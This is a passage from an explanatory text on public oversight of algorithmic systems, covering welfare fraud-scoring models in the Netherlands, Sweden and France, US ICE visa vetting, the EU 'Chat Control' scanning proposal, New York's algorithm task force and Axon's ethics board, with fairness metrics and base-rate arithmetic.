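b is a starting value and each T is the number from one tree. A standard formula then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Because each question depends on earlier answers, the same characteristic can raise one person's score and lower another's, so there is no single weight for sex that shows how the model treats women.

Rotterdam's model had 315 input variables and was trained on about 12,700 past investigations. The variables included age, sex, relationships, command of Dutch, mental health history and caseworkers' impressions of claimants. The city used the model to score roughly 30,000 people on welfare.

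Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* rebuilt the system and tested it by changing one characteristic in claimants' records, keeping the rest the same, and recalculating the score. If a woman's score fell when they changed only her recorded sex, the model had raised her score because she was a woman. They also changed several characteristics together, because people who differ in one usually differ in others. For example, a single mother is likely to differ from a childless man in income and housing as well as sex.

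Their article, which the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished, reported that the system discriminated by sex and ethnicity. Women tended to receive higher scores than otherwise identical men, and weak Dutch also raised scores. The finding on ethnicity relied partly on language, which is often a proxy for an immigrant background.

This method is good at showing how a model uses a characteristic, but it can't show whether the characteristic predicts real overpayments. To find that out, the city would have had to investigate a random sample of claimants. Even then, it would have had to defend using sex or language as grounds for suspicion. Moti's assurance also had little evidence behind it, since the city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

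Rotterdam had already paused the system before the investigation. It did so in 2021, after government-backed outside auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city may have been so forthcoming partly because it no longer had a working fraud system to protect.

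### Sweden's figures from another agency

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, has used machine learning to score benefit applicants since 2013. A high enough score automatically triggers an investigation. Lighthouse Reports first requested information about the system in October 2021, and the agency immediately refused. Over the next three years, the journalists sent dozens more requests, went to court twice and approached half a dozen public authorities. The agency rejected nearly every request, according to Lighthouse Reports.

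Lighthouse and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* eventually obtained unpublished data on thousands of applicants for a benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. Computer Weekly reports that they could get the data only because the Inspectorate for Social Security, which supervises the agency, had earlier requested it.

The journalists received figures for groups rather than the model. They applied six standard measures of fairness, including these three:

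- **Demographic parity** means that the system flags the same share of each group.
- **Predictive parity** means that flags are equally precise in each group. If 40% of flagged men had made an error, so had 40% of flagged women.
- **Equal false positive rates** mean that people who have done nothing wrong are equally likely to be flagged, whatever their group.

A system usually can't meet all such standards at once. Suppose a share *p* of a group has made errors, the system catches a share *t* of those people, and its precision is *v*. The false positive rate is then

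*t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

Suppose a system scores two groups of 10,000 people, and 10% of the first group and 20% of the second have made an error. In both groups, the system catches half of the people who made an error, and half of its flags are correct. It flags 1,000 people in the first group, including 500 of the 9,000 who made no error (5.6%). In the second group, it flags 2,000 people, including 1,000 of the 8,000 who made no error (12.5%). An agency could truthfully say that its flags are equally accurate for both groups, even though an innocent person in the second group is more than twice as likely to face an investigation.

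Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University, who helped establish this conflict mathematically, was one of eight specialists Lighthouse Reports thanks for reviewing parts of the Swedish analysis. The reviewers, most of them academics, helped make the method sound, but journalists had obtained the data.

According to Amnesty International (2024), which also reviewed the analysis, the system disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. Computer Weekly adds that it was largely ineffective at finding men and rich people who had committed fraud. This weakens the defence that the system merely reflected the facts, because a system that overlooks fraud by wealthier people is failing at its own task as well as treating groups unequally.

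The agency maintained that the system complied with Swedish law and that people entitled to the benefit would receive it whether or not it flagged them. That answers the charge that the software itself takes money away, but not the complaint that some groups must prove their honesty more often than others.

Amnesty International called for an immediate end to the system in November 2024. The Swedish data protection authority later opened an inspection. By the time the authority published a post on the case on 18 November 2025, the agency using the system had suspended it. The agency said it was checking whether the system complied with the EU's new AI law. Publicity probably helped prompt the inspection, but a regulator with legal powers was already involved when the agency suspended the system.

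### France's old code and new code

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, calculates more than 13 million scores every month from data on over 32 million people. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, asked for the source code under French law, which treats it as an administrative document. CNAF refused, saying that publishing it would hinder the fight against fraud.

La Quadrature appealed to CADA, the commission that advises on access to public records. In December 2022 CADA accepted CNAF's argument against releasing the version in use, but not older ones. Bastien Le Querrec, a lawyer at the group, recalls in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF* that CNAF then handed over the 2011 and 2014 versions but blacked out some criteria it was still using. The group used the old code to simulate different households and found that each additional sign of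 hardship tended to raise a household's score.

CNAF publishes an *odds ratio* for each variable in its current model. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it will not happen, so a 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9. A characteristic with an odds ratio of 2 doubles those odds to 2 to 9, a risk of about 18%. A second such characteristic doubles them again to 4 to 9, or about 31%. A characteristic with a ratio above 1 always raises the score if nothing else changes, which makes this kind of model easier to examine than Rotterdam's decision trees.

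In October 2024 La Quadrature and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to make CNAF abandon the system. Ten more had joined by January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). France's ombudsperson said in an opinion to the court that a presumption of indirect discrimination seemed to be established, because the tool appeared to lead to too many checks on the poorest people.

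Some of the strongest evidence came from CNAF's own statisticians, who compared the 5% of claimants with the highest scores with all claimants in 2024. People on minimum income, housing aid and benefits for disabled children were over-represented in the top 5% under both the old model and its planned replacement. CNAF had shared the study with its AI ethics committee, which includes some of the organisations challenging it in court. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief supporting those organisations, says CNAF then told the court that the study wasn't reliable or significant.

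The brief answers that the study covered every claimant, so sampling error can't explain the result. It also calculates that in 2021 CNAF carried out 254,158 checks because of high scores, or about 1.9% of its 13.66 million households. The top 5% should therefore include almost everyone the algorithm selected. This is persuasive, although the imbalance could be larger or smaller among the people checked. CNAF could settle the question by publishing the same comparison for them.

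CNAF stresses that the algorithm accounted for less than 1% of its 31.5 million checks in 2024, according to Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles* (2026). That could still be almost 315,000 checks in a year, so the small percentage is a poor guide to how many people the scores affect.

The legal dispute is partly about whether the decision to check someone is automated. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision. CNAF argues that a human inspector decides whether to open a check. But according to November 2025 minutes of its ethics committee, inspectors see cases in order of score and check almost all of the top 1%. This suggests that the score largely determines who faces a check.

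The claimants also allege direct discrimination. CNAF replies that it needs the disputed characteristics to calculate benefits. The claimants accept that use, but object when a protected characteristic also raises a person's risk score. CNAF's best argument is that any method affects some groups more than others. It told the court that choosing people at random, or by the size of their payments, would shift the burden of checks to other groups. That's true, but it doesn't justify the current distribution of checks.

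On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the source code of its new model, including the weights. Five days later, according to the claimants, it filed a defence that still argued for keeping the current code secret and didn't mention the publication. At the end of January the claimants had the code for earlier and later models but were still waiting for the 2018 model, which was central to their case. CNAF had been using that model when it refused their original demand. The claimants expected a public hearing in spring 2026, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled since.

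### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to find such problems before adopting its system. *Smart Check* was meant to select new welfare applications for closer investigation. The city wanted fewer needless investigations and fairer treatment than caseworkers provided. It hired the consultancy Deloitte and consulted academic specialists and its Participation Council, a body of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project because it did not want applicants treated as suspects at all, so improving the model could not have resolved its objection.

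Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and used only 15 variables, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. It was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that shows how much each variable contributes to the result. The city left out sex, age and nationality, but tests showed that the first version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. Other variables evidently carried some of the same information.

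The developers tried to correct this by *reweighting* the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. The new version treated the groups more equally in tests, so the city began a trial on real applications in 2023.

The correction failed in the trial, where Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often than other applicants. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding those who warranted investigation. The reversal of the bias could have come from the reweighting, a different mix of applicants or the small number of cases, and the trial can't distinguish between these explanations. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000. It later gave Lighthouse Reports and its media partners access to the model for their own analysis.

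Amsterdam ended its Smart Check pilot without a court order. The city had said beforehand that Smart Check should be fairer and more effective than its existing process, so there was little to dispute when the trial failed. A pilot was also easier to abandon than a system that staff already depended on. Going back to caseworkers didn't make selection fair, since they can be biased too and their reasoning is harder to test, but it spared the city from adding a costly system that had shown no benefit.

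### Would disclosure help fraudsters?

The agencies have some reason to fear that disclosure would help fraudsters avoid detection. The Dutch government gave parliament examples of possible warning signs for SyRI, including several lock-up garages and several vehicles registered to one person within a short time. A fraudster who learned that the system looked for these signs could register the next car in a relative's name.

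However, AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* points out that people already knew or could guess many of SyRI's factors. The agencies' argument also doesn't apply to fixed traits such as age, and a French household would gain little by giving up its housing aid to look less suspicious.

The French release is the best practical evidence so far on whether publishing a scoring model helps fraudsters. CNAF had argued for years that publishing current code would help them, but it then published a model's weights in the same month it began using the model. Its managers must have considered the risk tolerable, although pressure from the lawsuit may have influenced them. CNAF could test its argument by comparing how often checks prompted by high scores found overpayments before and after January 2026, allowing for the change of model.

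In 2018 a Dutch political party drafted a motion asking for a technical audit of SyRI if publication was impossible. The state secretary for social affairs advised against it, using the same argument that offenders would adapt, but they could not have adapted to a model that only sworn auditors had seen. Sweden's refusals were even harder to justify when they covered results for whole groups, because knowing that a system wrongly flags women more often than men does not tell a fraudster how to escape detection. Zaccour and colleagues recommend publishing such statistics as a minimum.

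Agencies could also choose some of their investigations at random. A fraudster who had studied the model would then still risk being checked, and auditors could estimate how common errors are among the people the model doesn't flag, which they can't do from past investigations.

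## Open letters on planned systems: US visa vetting and EU message scanning

Amsterdam could abandon Smart Check easily because the software was still being tested. Critics can act even earlier, while a system is only a tender or a draft law. Specialists objected at that stage in 2017 to planned US software for judging foreign visitors, and since 2023 they have objected to an EU proposal to search private messages for child sexual abuse.

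### Software to pick out good visitors

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), wanted to automate its checks on foreign visitors and asked companies for ideas at an "industry day" in July 2017. The plan became public when a news site reported on the event (Patel, 2017, *Extreme Vetting by Algorithm*). The software was to search Facebook, Twitter and the wider internet and determine whether a visitor might commit crimes or terrorist acts, or was a "positively contributing member of society", according to Techdirt's *ICE Drops Extreme Vetting Software Plan* (2018). Privacy International's *US Immigration and Customs Enforcement abandons machine learning to identify terrorists* reports that ICE expected the software to flag at least 10,000 people a year for investigation.

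In mid-November 2017, 54 computer scientists, engineers, mathematicians and other experts wrote to the acting secretary of DHS, asking her to reconsider. The Intercept (2017) reports that the lawyers Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University and Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice organised the letter.

The experts objected that nobody had defined a positive contribution to society in a way a computer could measure. Welfare agencies could at least train their software on past investigations, but there is no comparable record of which visitors benefited the country. A developer would have had to substitute something measurable, such as income, which would have ranked a currency trader above a nurse. Auditors would also have had no standard to check the finished system against.

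Terrorism is easier to define, but it is extremely rare. Suppose that 100 of the people vetted in a year were planning serious violence and the software flagged every one of them. If ICE still wanted 10,000 flags, 9,900 would be wrong, so precision could not exceed 1% however good the software was. Counting ordinary crimes too would raise that limit, though most visitors don't commit those either.

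Substitute measures can also stand in for protected traits. A program that treated posts in Arabic or links to a mosque as warning signs would largely sort people by religion and national origin. A coalition of 56 civil rights and other groups made this point in a separate letter, the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Coalition Letter to DHS Opposing Extreme Vetting Initiative* (2017), which called the plan "ineffective and discriminatory". Keeping the two letters separate was sensible because an official who favoured strict immigration control could accept the experts' technical case without accepting the coalition's politics. By contrast, the American Physical Society had let its study of beam weapons and its opposition to deploying missile defences appear only a day apart.

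### Why ICE dropped the software

The letter had no visible effect for months. On 8 March 2018 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, warned Democrats on a House committee that DHS was still looking for a company to analyse social media with machine learning (*DHS Visa Lifecycle Vetting Initiative*, 2018). ICE had given the programme this blander name without changing its aims, according to Gizmodo's *ICE Rebrands Its AI-Enhanced ‘Extreme Vetting’ Plan as ‘Visa Lifecycle Vetting’*. On 17 May *The Washington Post* reported that ICE had quietly dropped the machine-learning requirement and would hire a contractor to supply staff.

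Sources explain the change in two ways. According to *ICE drops its pursuit of extreme vetting software* (2018), a blog summary of the *Post*'s report, ICE had consulted companies and found neither ready-made software that would do the job nor a cheaper custom product. Critics thought they had won the argument. In the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Thompson Statement on ICE Abandoning its Extreme Vetting Program* (2018), Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, was glad that DHS and ICE "agreed with us". Sharma (2019), writing for the legal site Lawfare, also connects the retreat to "widespread outrage".

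None of these accounts cites an internal document showing what changed officials' minds. ICE's own explanation is close to the experts' warning that no available method could do what the agency wanted, so the decision supports the letter's accuracy whether or not the letter influenced anyone. Most likely, ICE found no convincing product on the market, and the letter made it more embarrassing to settle for a weak one.

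The monitoring continued. ICE planned to have about 180 people watch the social media posts of 10,000 visitors, or roughly 56 visitors each, according to POGO's *ICE Backs Down on “Extreme Vetting” Automated Social Media Scanning*. In August 2018 DHS awarded General Dynamics a $113 million contract for the work. Human reviewers would face the same vague target and scarcity of real threats. But the experts had argued that computers could not make these judgements, so ICE could meet their objection by hiring people to make them.

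### Searching messages on the user's own phone

On 11 May 2022, the European Commission proposed its Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse, which critics call "Chat Control". Under the original text, a court or independent authority could issue a *detection order* requiring a messaging service to search for abuse material or for *grooming*, an adult's attempt to win a child's trust for sexual purposes. An order could last up to 24 months for abuse material and up to 12 months for grooming. Mondaq's *Chat Control* notes that the orders could cover services with *end-to-end encryption*, such as WhatsApp and Signal.

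On these services, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys to a message, so the company that carries it cannot read it or search it on its servers. The search has to take place on a user's device, which is why engineers call it *client-side scanning*. For a photograph, it would work roughly like this:

1. Before the app encrypts the photograph, software on the phone computes a *perceptual hash*, a short fingerprint that hardly changes when somebody resizes or compresses the picture.
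2. The software compares the fingerprint with a list made from known abuse images. To find new images, it uses an AI classifier, which estimates how likely a picture is to show abuse.
3. If the software finds a match, it reports the photograph. Otherwise the app encrypts and sends it as usual.

More than 300 scientists objected to the EU's planned message scanning in their first letter, on 4 July 2023, according to EDRi's *Open letter*. Their central point about encryption is that it is supposed to keep a message between the sender and the recipient. Client-side scanning leaves the cipher intact, as Clipper did, but gives someone else a way to learn what the message contains. Supporters can truthfully say that the message still travels encrypted, but the sender's phone has already examined it and may report it.

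The researchers also worry that users would not control the software and that a government could have it search for other material, such as memes that mock the government, according to F-News' summary of their December 2026 letter in *EU-Chatkontrolle*. This would take little engineering, since the phone compares fingerprints the same way whatever pictures they came from. A law could forbid such searches, but users would have to trust every later government to obey it.

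### How many false alarms?

The signatories of the December 2026 letter wrote that nobody can currently build a reliable detector of new abuse material or grooming "with error rates below a few percent", according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. At such error rates, precision depends on how rare the target is, as it does with fraudulent tax returns.

If a service carries 1 billion pictures a day and one in a million shows abuse, it carries 1,000 abuse pictures a day. Software that catches 90% of those would find 900. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements. The table shows how many innocent pictures the software would also flag at different false-positive rates.

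| Innocent pictures wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10 million | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 million | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 1 | 99.9% |

The first row assumes better performance than the researchers' "few percent", yet only about one flag in 11,000 would be correct. If abuse pictures were ten times as common, precision would still be only 0.09%. False alarms would also overwhelm the existing reporting system. Punto Informatico's *Deepfake AI e streaming di abusi sui minori diventano reati* puts reports of online child abuse in 2025 at just over 23 million, and the software in the first row would produce more flags than that in three days.

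However, "error rate" is ambiguous. A developer can make a classifier flag only the pictures it scores highest, which produces fewer false alarms but misses more abuse. The letter's figure does not show how much abuse a detector still finds at each false-positive rate on realistic messages, which lawmakers would need to know to choose between the rows of the table.

Human reviewers could stop most false alarms from reaching the police. A person checking one picture every ten seconds for eight hours would get through 2,880, so checking 10 million in a day would take about 3,500 people. A large company could perhaps afford that, but its staff would spend their days looking at private pictures of people who had done nothing wrong.

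Detecting known images by matching their fingerprints should produce far fewer accidental errors than using a classifier. Citing recent studies of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used matching system, and similar tools, the researchers say that the tools are less precise than their makers claimed, that abusers can evade them, and that an attacker could cause hundreds of thousands of innocent users to be falsely accused. A low accidental error rate would not prevent such an attack, because the attacker would create the false matches deliberately.

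### What the Commission and child-protection groups answer

Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, replied to the first letter in July 2023 that the law did not prescribe any particular technology. An opinion article in Euronews (2023) answered that services would still need some technology to comply, and that none could reliably detect new abuse images or grooming. This reply is strong because a law can require something impossible without specifying how to do it. The article's claim that such technology will not be feasible for decades is much weaker, because base-rate arithmetic shows how accurate a detector must be but cannot rule out that someone will build one.

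The Commission's best argument is the scale of the abuse. Annual reports rose from 1 million in 2010 to more than 23 million in 2025, and reports of grooming increased more than thirtyfold in five years. Even if only a small share of those 23 million reports describe actual crimes, the number of crimes is very large. Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which works to remove abuse images from the internet, told TechRadar that because of this scale, it would be a mistake to search only the messages of individual suspects. Such a search would miss abusers whom nobody suspects yet. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, has dismissed the technical objections as misconceptions about how detection works.

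Supporters wrote their own letters, as in India. Public figures and lawyers backed the Commission's draft in Child Safety in Europe's *Open Letter In Support of CSA Regulation* (2023), and IWF (2026) joined 108 other organisations in calling for a strong law. In *We Are Those Children*, Phoenix 11, a group of abuse survivors, complained that the scientists did not appear to have consulted any survivors.

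That criticism was fair, because the letter weighed the law's effects on society as a whole, and survivors know better than cryptographers what it is like when pictures of their abuse keep circulating.

### Apple's withdrawn plan

In August 2021, nine months before the Commission published its proposal, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known abuse images before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. Apple also published technical descriptions of the system. To guard against false alarms, Apple would be able to review a user's matching photographs only after about 30 matches.

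If an innocent photograph has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the list, a user with 10,000 photographs has about a 1% chance of at least one false match, but practically no chance of 30. This calculation holds only if the errors are independent. Within weeks, researchers had extracted a version of Apple's matching software from existing iPhones and made pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint. An attacker who knew a fingerprint on the list might therefore have been able to send someone 30 harmless-looking pictures that matched it. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that it had planned further checks.

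Security researchers and privacy groups also objected that governments would press Apple to search for other material. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, the same month it introduced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photographs. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) lists the cancellation among earlier events in the dispute. Apple later explained, much as its critics had, that scanning everyone's stored photographs would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to wider surveillance. Apple could withdraw the plan without anyone's permission, and it had a reputation for privacy to protect.

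### What lawmakers changed between the letters

The EU proposal had to pass both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Parliament acted first, excluding end-to-end encrypted services from detection orders in November 2023, four months after the first letter.

The Council took longer, and a Belgian draft in 2024 included client-side scanning under the name "upload moderation". Researchers wrote another open letter that May. Hungary's draft of 9 September dropped scanning for new abuse material and grooming, according to the Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on 9 September Text*. False alarms were likely to be worst for those two targets. Researchers still objected in a *Joint statement of scientists and researchers* (2024) because encrypted services would have to scan every image for known abuse material.

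Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* reports that a Danish draft of July 2025 limited scanning to images and web addresses. According to TU Darmstadt's *Chat Control*, the researchers who signed the next letter, that September, welcomed some improvements but still considered on-device scanning disproportionate and easy to evade. The university thought the new draft had weakened some earlier safeguards.

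On 30 October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council, proposed removing compulsory detection altogether. According to Mondaq, it cited persistent concerns about fundamental rights, cybersecurity and the reliability of the available technology. These were also the letters' main subjects, so the proposal is the best evidence that the technical case had reached governments.

It mattered which governments the letter reached, because four or more countries with over 35% of the EU's population can together block a proposal in the Council. Germany alone has almost a fifth of the EU's population. Patrick Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’*, a campaigner's account from September 2025, named Germany as the most important undecided country. Shortly before Denmark gave way, the German government rejected searches of people who were not under suspicion. However, campaigners and Germany's own data protection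 authorities had raised similar objections, so the researchers cannot claim all the credit.

Open letters had less success against voluntary scanning. An interim law had let companies search private messages for abuse material since 2021, and the Danish compromise would make that permission permanent. heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts* reports that 18 professors and researchers warned in November 2025 that this was dangerous too. TechRadar's *Chat Control "brings high risks to society" say privacy experts* reported that their letter seemed to have influenced a Council meeting, but the Council still adopted the compromise on 26 November.

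The interim law expired on 3 April 2026 after Parliament refused to extend it, but governments revived it that summer. On 9 July, 314 members of Parliament voted to reject it and 276 to keep it, according to Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz*, though other published counts differ. The rejection failed because it needed 360 votes. Parliament added an exemption for anything that is, has been or will be end-to-end encrypted, and the words "will be" rule out scanning before encryption.

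That success was partly tactical. tportal's *'Kontrola chata'* reports that some privacy advocates had hoped the exemption would lead governments to reject the whole text, but 25 of the 27 governments accepted it on 23 July. Birgit Sippel, Parliament's lead negotiator, said that a clear majority of members had also wanted to limit scanning to known material, but that the rules required more votes than they had.

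Talks on the permanent law at the end of September still brought no agreement on scanning private chats, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reported on 1 December that negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out. But a leaked paper from Ireland, the Council's new chair, proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*.

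Researchers published their fifth large letter the same day. The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* reported 594 signatories with a relevant doctorate or equivalent distinction, and the number soon passed 600. The signatories supported Parliament's position that authorities should search only the messages of suspects identified by a judicial authority. On 2 December there was still no permanent law, and negotiators were due to meet again on 8 December. Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 allows companies to scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted but does not require them to. It applies until 3 April 2028 or until a permanent law replaces it.

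### When a letter can do an audit's work

People often take these cases to show that a letter works if it arrives before a system is in use, relies on a published design and reaches someone with the power to stop it. The EU dispute comes closest to testing the point about timing, because many of the same arguments had different results there. Lawmakers dropped compulsory scanning of encrypted messages, which had never begun. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo already scan messages voluntarily, and when the permission for this expired, lawmakers restored it within four months. The comparison is imperfect because voluntary scanning also demands less of companies and doesn't affect encryption.

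A published design lets critics quote what the deployer said the system would do. ICE had asked for a prediction of people's contribution to society, so it could hardly reply that the experts had misunderstood a secret feature.

Missile defence is a counterexample, because Parnas's case against it met all three conditions but Congress only trimmed the budget. Someone with a veto also needs a reason to use it. Apple had its reputation to consider, and ICE apparently had no suitable product to buy. These letters are also well known partly because they had some success, so they are a poor guide to how often governments and companies ignore such appeals.

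Open letters cannot provide measurements of a running system, but the companies that scan messages in Europe could count how many flagged pictures their reviewers found to be innocent. If the companies let outsiders check those records, lawmakers would no longer have to rely on assumed error rates, at least for unencrypted messages.

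## Advisory panels appointed by the bodies they advise

Members of an advisory panel may see more than the signatories of an open letter, but the deployer usually sets the terms. New York City withheld information from a panel on its algorithms, the police-equipment maker Axon overruled its ethics board, and the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed a board of cybersecurity experts in the middle of an inquiry.

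### From a disclosure bill to a task force

James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, could not answer constituents' questions about decisions city agencies made with software. In August 2017 he introduced a bill to make agencies publish the source code of any algorithm they used to target services, impose penalties or guide policing, and let the public test it. At a hearing that October, city officials warned that publication could expose their systems to attack and help people game them. European welfare agencies made a similar argument about fraud scoring.

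According to Richardson's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), one draft of the bill dropped the source code requirement but required the city to publish a list of every system in use and to justify in writing any decision to withhold technical details. By December negotiators had removed all the disclosure requirements and kept only a task force to study the subject. The council passed this version 47 to 0, and it became law in January 2018 without the mayor's signature.

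The law gave the task force 18 months to recommend how the city should choose systems for review, explain their decisions to the people affected, detect unequal effects on protected groups, respond to harm and inform the public. The task force also had to consider whether the city could archive its systems. The mayor appointed all the members and the chair. The mayor or chair could keep members out of meetings that dealt with confidential information, and agencies did not have to follow the recommendations. The law, which the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) reprinted in its final report, gave the task force no right to demand records.

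Eleven of the 20 people on the task force came from outside city government, and eight of those held university posts. They included Julia Stoyanovich of New York University (NYU), Jeannette Wing of Columbia, Solon Barocas of Cornell and Microsoft Research, and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of NYU's AI Now Institute. The other nine members, including all three chairs, were city officials. The outsiders' majority was of little use because the final report recommended only what members could agree on.

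### The list New York would not produce

The task force spent much of its first year debating what counted as an automated decision system. The law's definition covered any computerised algorithm that helped an agency make decisions, which could include a spreadsheet adding up a column of figures. Outside members repeatedly asked which systems the city was using. At a council hearing on 4 April 2019, the task force's chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, said the city did not plan to produce a list of its systems for the task force or the public. The chairs also admitted that, nearly 11 months after the mayor appointed it, the task force had not reviewed any city systems.

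An outside member told the hearing that the task force needed this information to do its job, and asked the council to help obtain it. A week later AI Now published its own list, compiled from press reports and public documents. The city eventually worked out a legal review process and showed the task force four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. The final report, published in November 2019, names the departments but doesn't describe what the systems did or how well they worked.

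In May 2018, the month the mayor appointed the task force, the city's child welfare agency began using a program that ranks child abuse investigations by the predicted risk of severe harm to a child. One of the agency's deputy commissioners sat on the task force, yet the program was not among the four examples. It has since drawn criticism for relying on variables that correlate with poverty, such as neighbourhood and family size, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025).

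The task force could recommend procedures without evidence about particular systems. It proposed a central office to set policy, guidelines for deciding which systems to examine first, public reporting, a website for questions and complaints, and tests for differences in error rates between groups. These were sensible ideas, but the task force could not determine whether any program in New York was inaccurate or unfair. Members disagreed about whether the central office should have enforcement powers, so the task force left those powers out of its report. It acknowledged in the report that it sometimes chose a more general recommendation over a specific one to reach consensus.

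Whittaker said afterwards that the report "could have been written without a task force convened", according to WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019). AI Now also published a "shadow report", *Confronting Black Boxes*, edited by its director of policy research, Rashida Richardson, with contributions from civil rights groups and academics. It predates the official report, so it doesn't assess the official recommendations. It is mainly useful as a record of the process, though not a neutral one, because AI Now's co-founder had lost the argument over access.

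The city's spokesperson, Laura Feyer, defended the task force in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*. She said it was the first of its kind in the country, had reviewed specific examples, and had produced a report that reflected "an overwhelming consensus on key, actionable recommendations". The official report adds that the broad definition made it hard to tell which tools to show members, and that showing them raised legal, privacy and commercial problems. Those problems could justify an incomplete list or a confidentiality agreement, but the city could have offered either in the first month.

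### What New York has legislated since

A week after the official report appeared, council member Peter Koo introduced a bill requiring agencies to report their algorithms every year. It became Local Law 35. *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), from the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation, is the fourth list published under that law. Agencies must report a tool only if it uses machine learning or similar analysis, helps to make decisions, and materially affects the public's rights, benefits, safety or other interests. They reported 31 tools in 2022 and 86 in 2025.

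The outside members were therefore right that the city could produce a useful list. But the officials' objection to the 2018 definition also had merit, because the list became workable under a narrower one. Whittaker and other outside members had argued for keeping the definition broad.

The list now has a fairly detailed entry on the child welfare program. The agency conducts about 50,000 investigations a year but can give only about 3,000 of them an extra quality review, so it uses the program to choose which ones. It trained the current version on about 815,000 records from closed investigations. The entry does not include an error rate or a comparison of results for different groups of families. An outside expert could use the entry to decide what to ask for, but not to judge whether the program works.

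The city has had less success creating an office to check these tools. When the task force finished, Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of algorithms officer to continue its work. Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) quotes Richardson calling this an effort "to seem like they did something". Her suspicion proved reasonable, since the next mayor, Eric Adams, abolished the post in 2022 and gave its duties to a new technology office.

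On 25 November 2025 the council unanimously passed a package of bills called the GUARD Act. It creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which must take complaints from the public and assess the risks of tools before agencies use them, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). The New York City Council (2025) says the office will also be responsible for corrective action, a much stronger role than the task force had. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, had objected at an October hearing that the bills set no specific criteria for an audit.

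The law required the city to set up the office by June 2026, and the budget included $1.4 million for six employees. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of the office in July. Richardson, one of the task force's harshest critics, now advises City Hall on technology. This gives her a chance to influence how the office works, but it also means she works for the administration that the office is supposed to check.

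### Why Axon listened in 2019 but not in 2022

Axon makes Taser stun guns and many of the body cameras that American police wear. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. In 2019 the board advised Axon not to put face recognition on its cameras, because the technology was not accurate enough and did not work equally well for people of different races and sexes. Axon agreed, and it also followed the board's advice against a tool for collecting data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*. The Policing Project is a centre at NYU's law school led by Barry Friedman, who was a member of the board.

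Axon gave up fairly little by accepting the advice on face recognition. It was not yet selling the feature, and a false match could have led an officer to treat an innocent person as a dangerous suspect. Axon also ruled out the technology only for the time being, so it could reconsider if accuracy improved. The decision may still have been sincere, but the board's advice coincided with good commercial reasons for caution.

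The company's chief executive, Rick Smith, was much more attached to the idea of a Taser drone. In his 2019 book *The End of Killing*, he had proposed putting such drones in schools, according to Fortune (2022). The board spent more than a year studying a Taser drone for police and voted 8 to 4 against even a limited pilot. It had never considered the drone as an answer to mass shootings, according to The Markup (2023).

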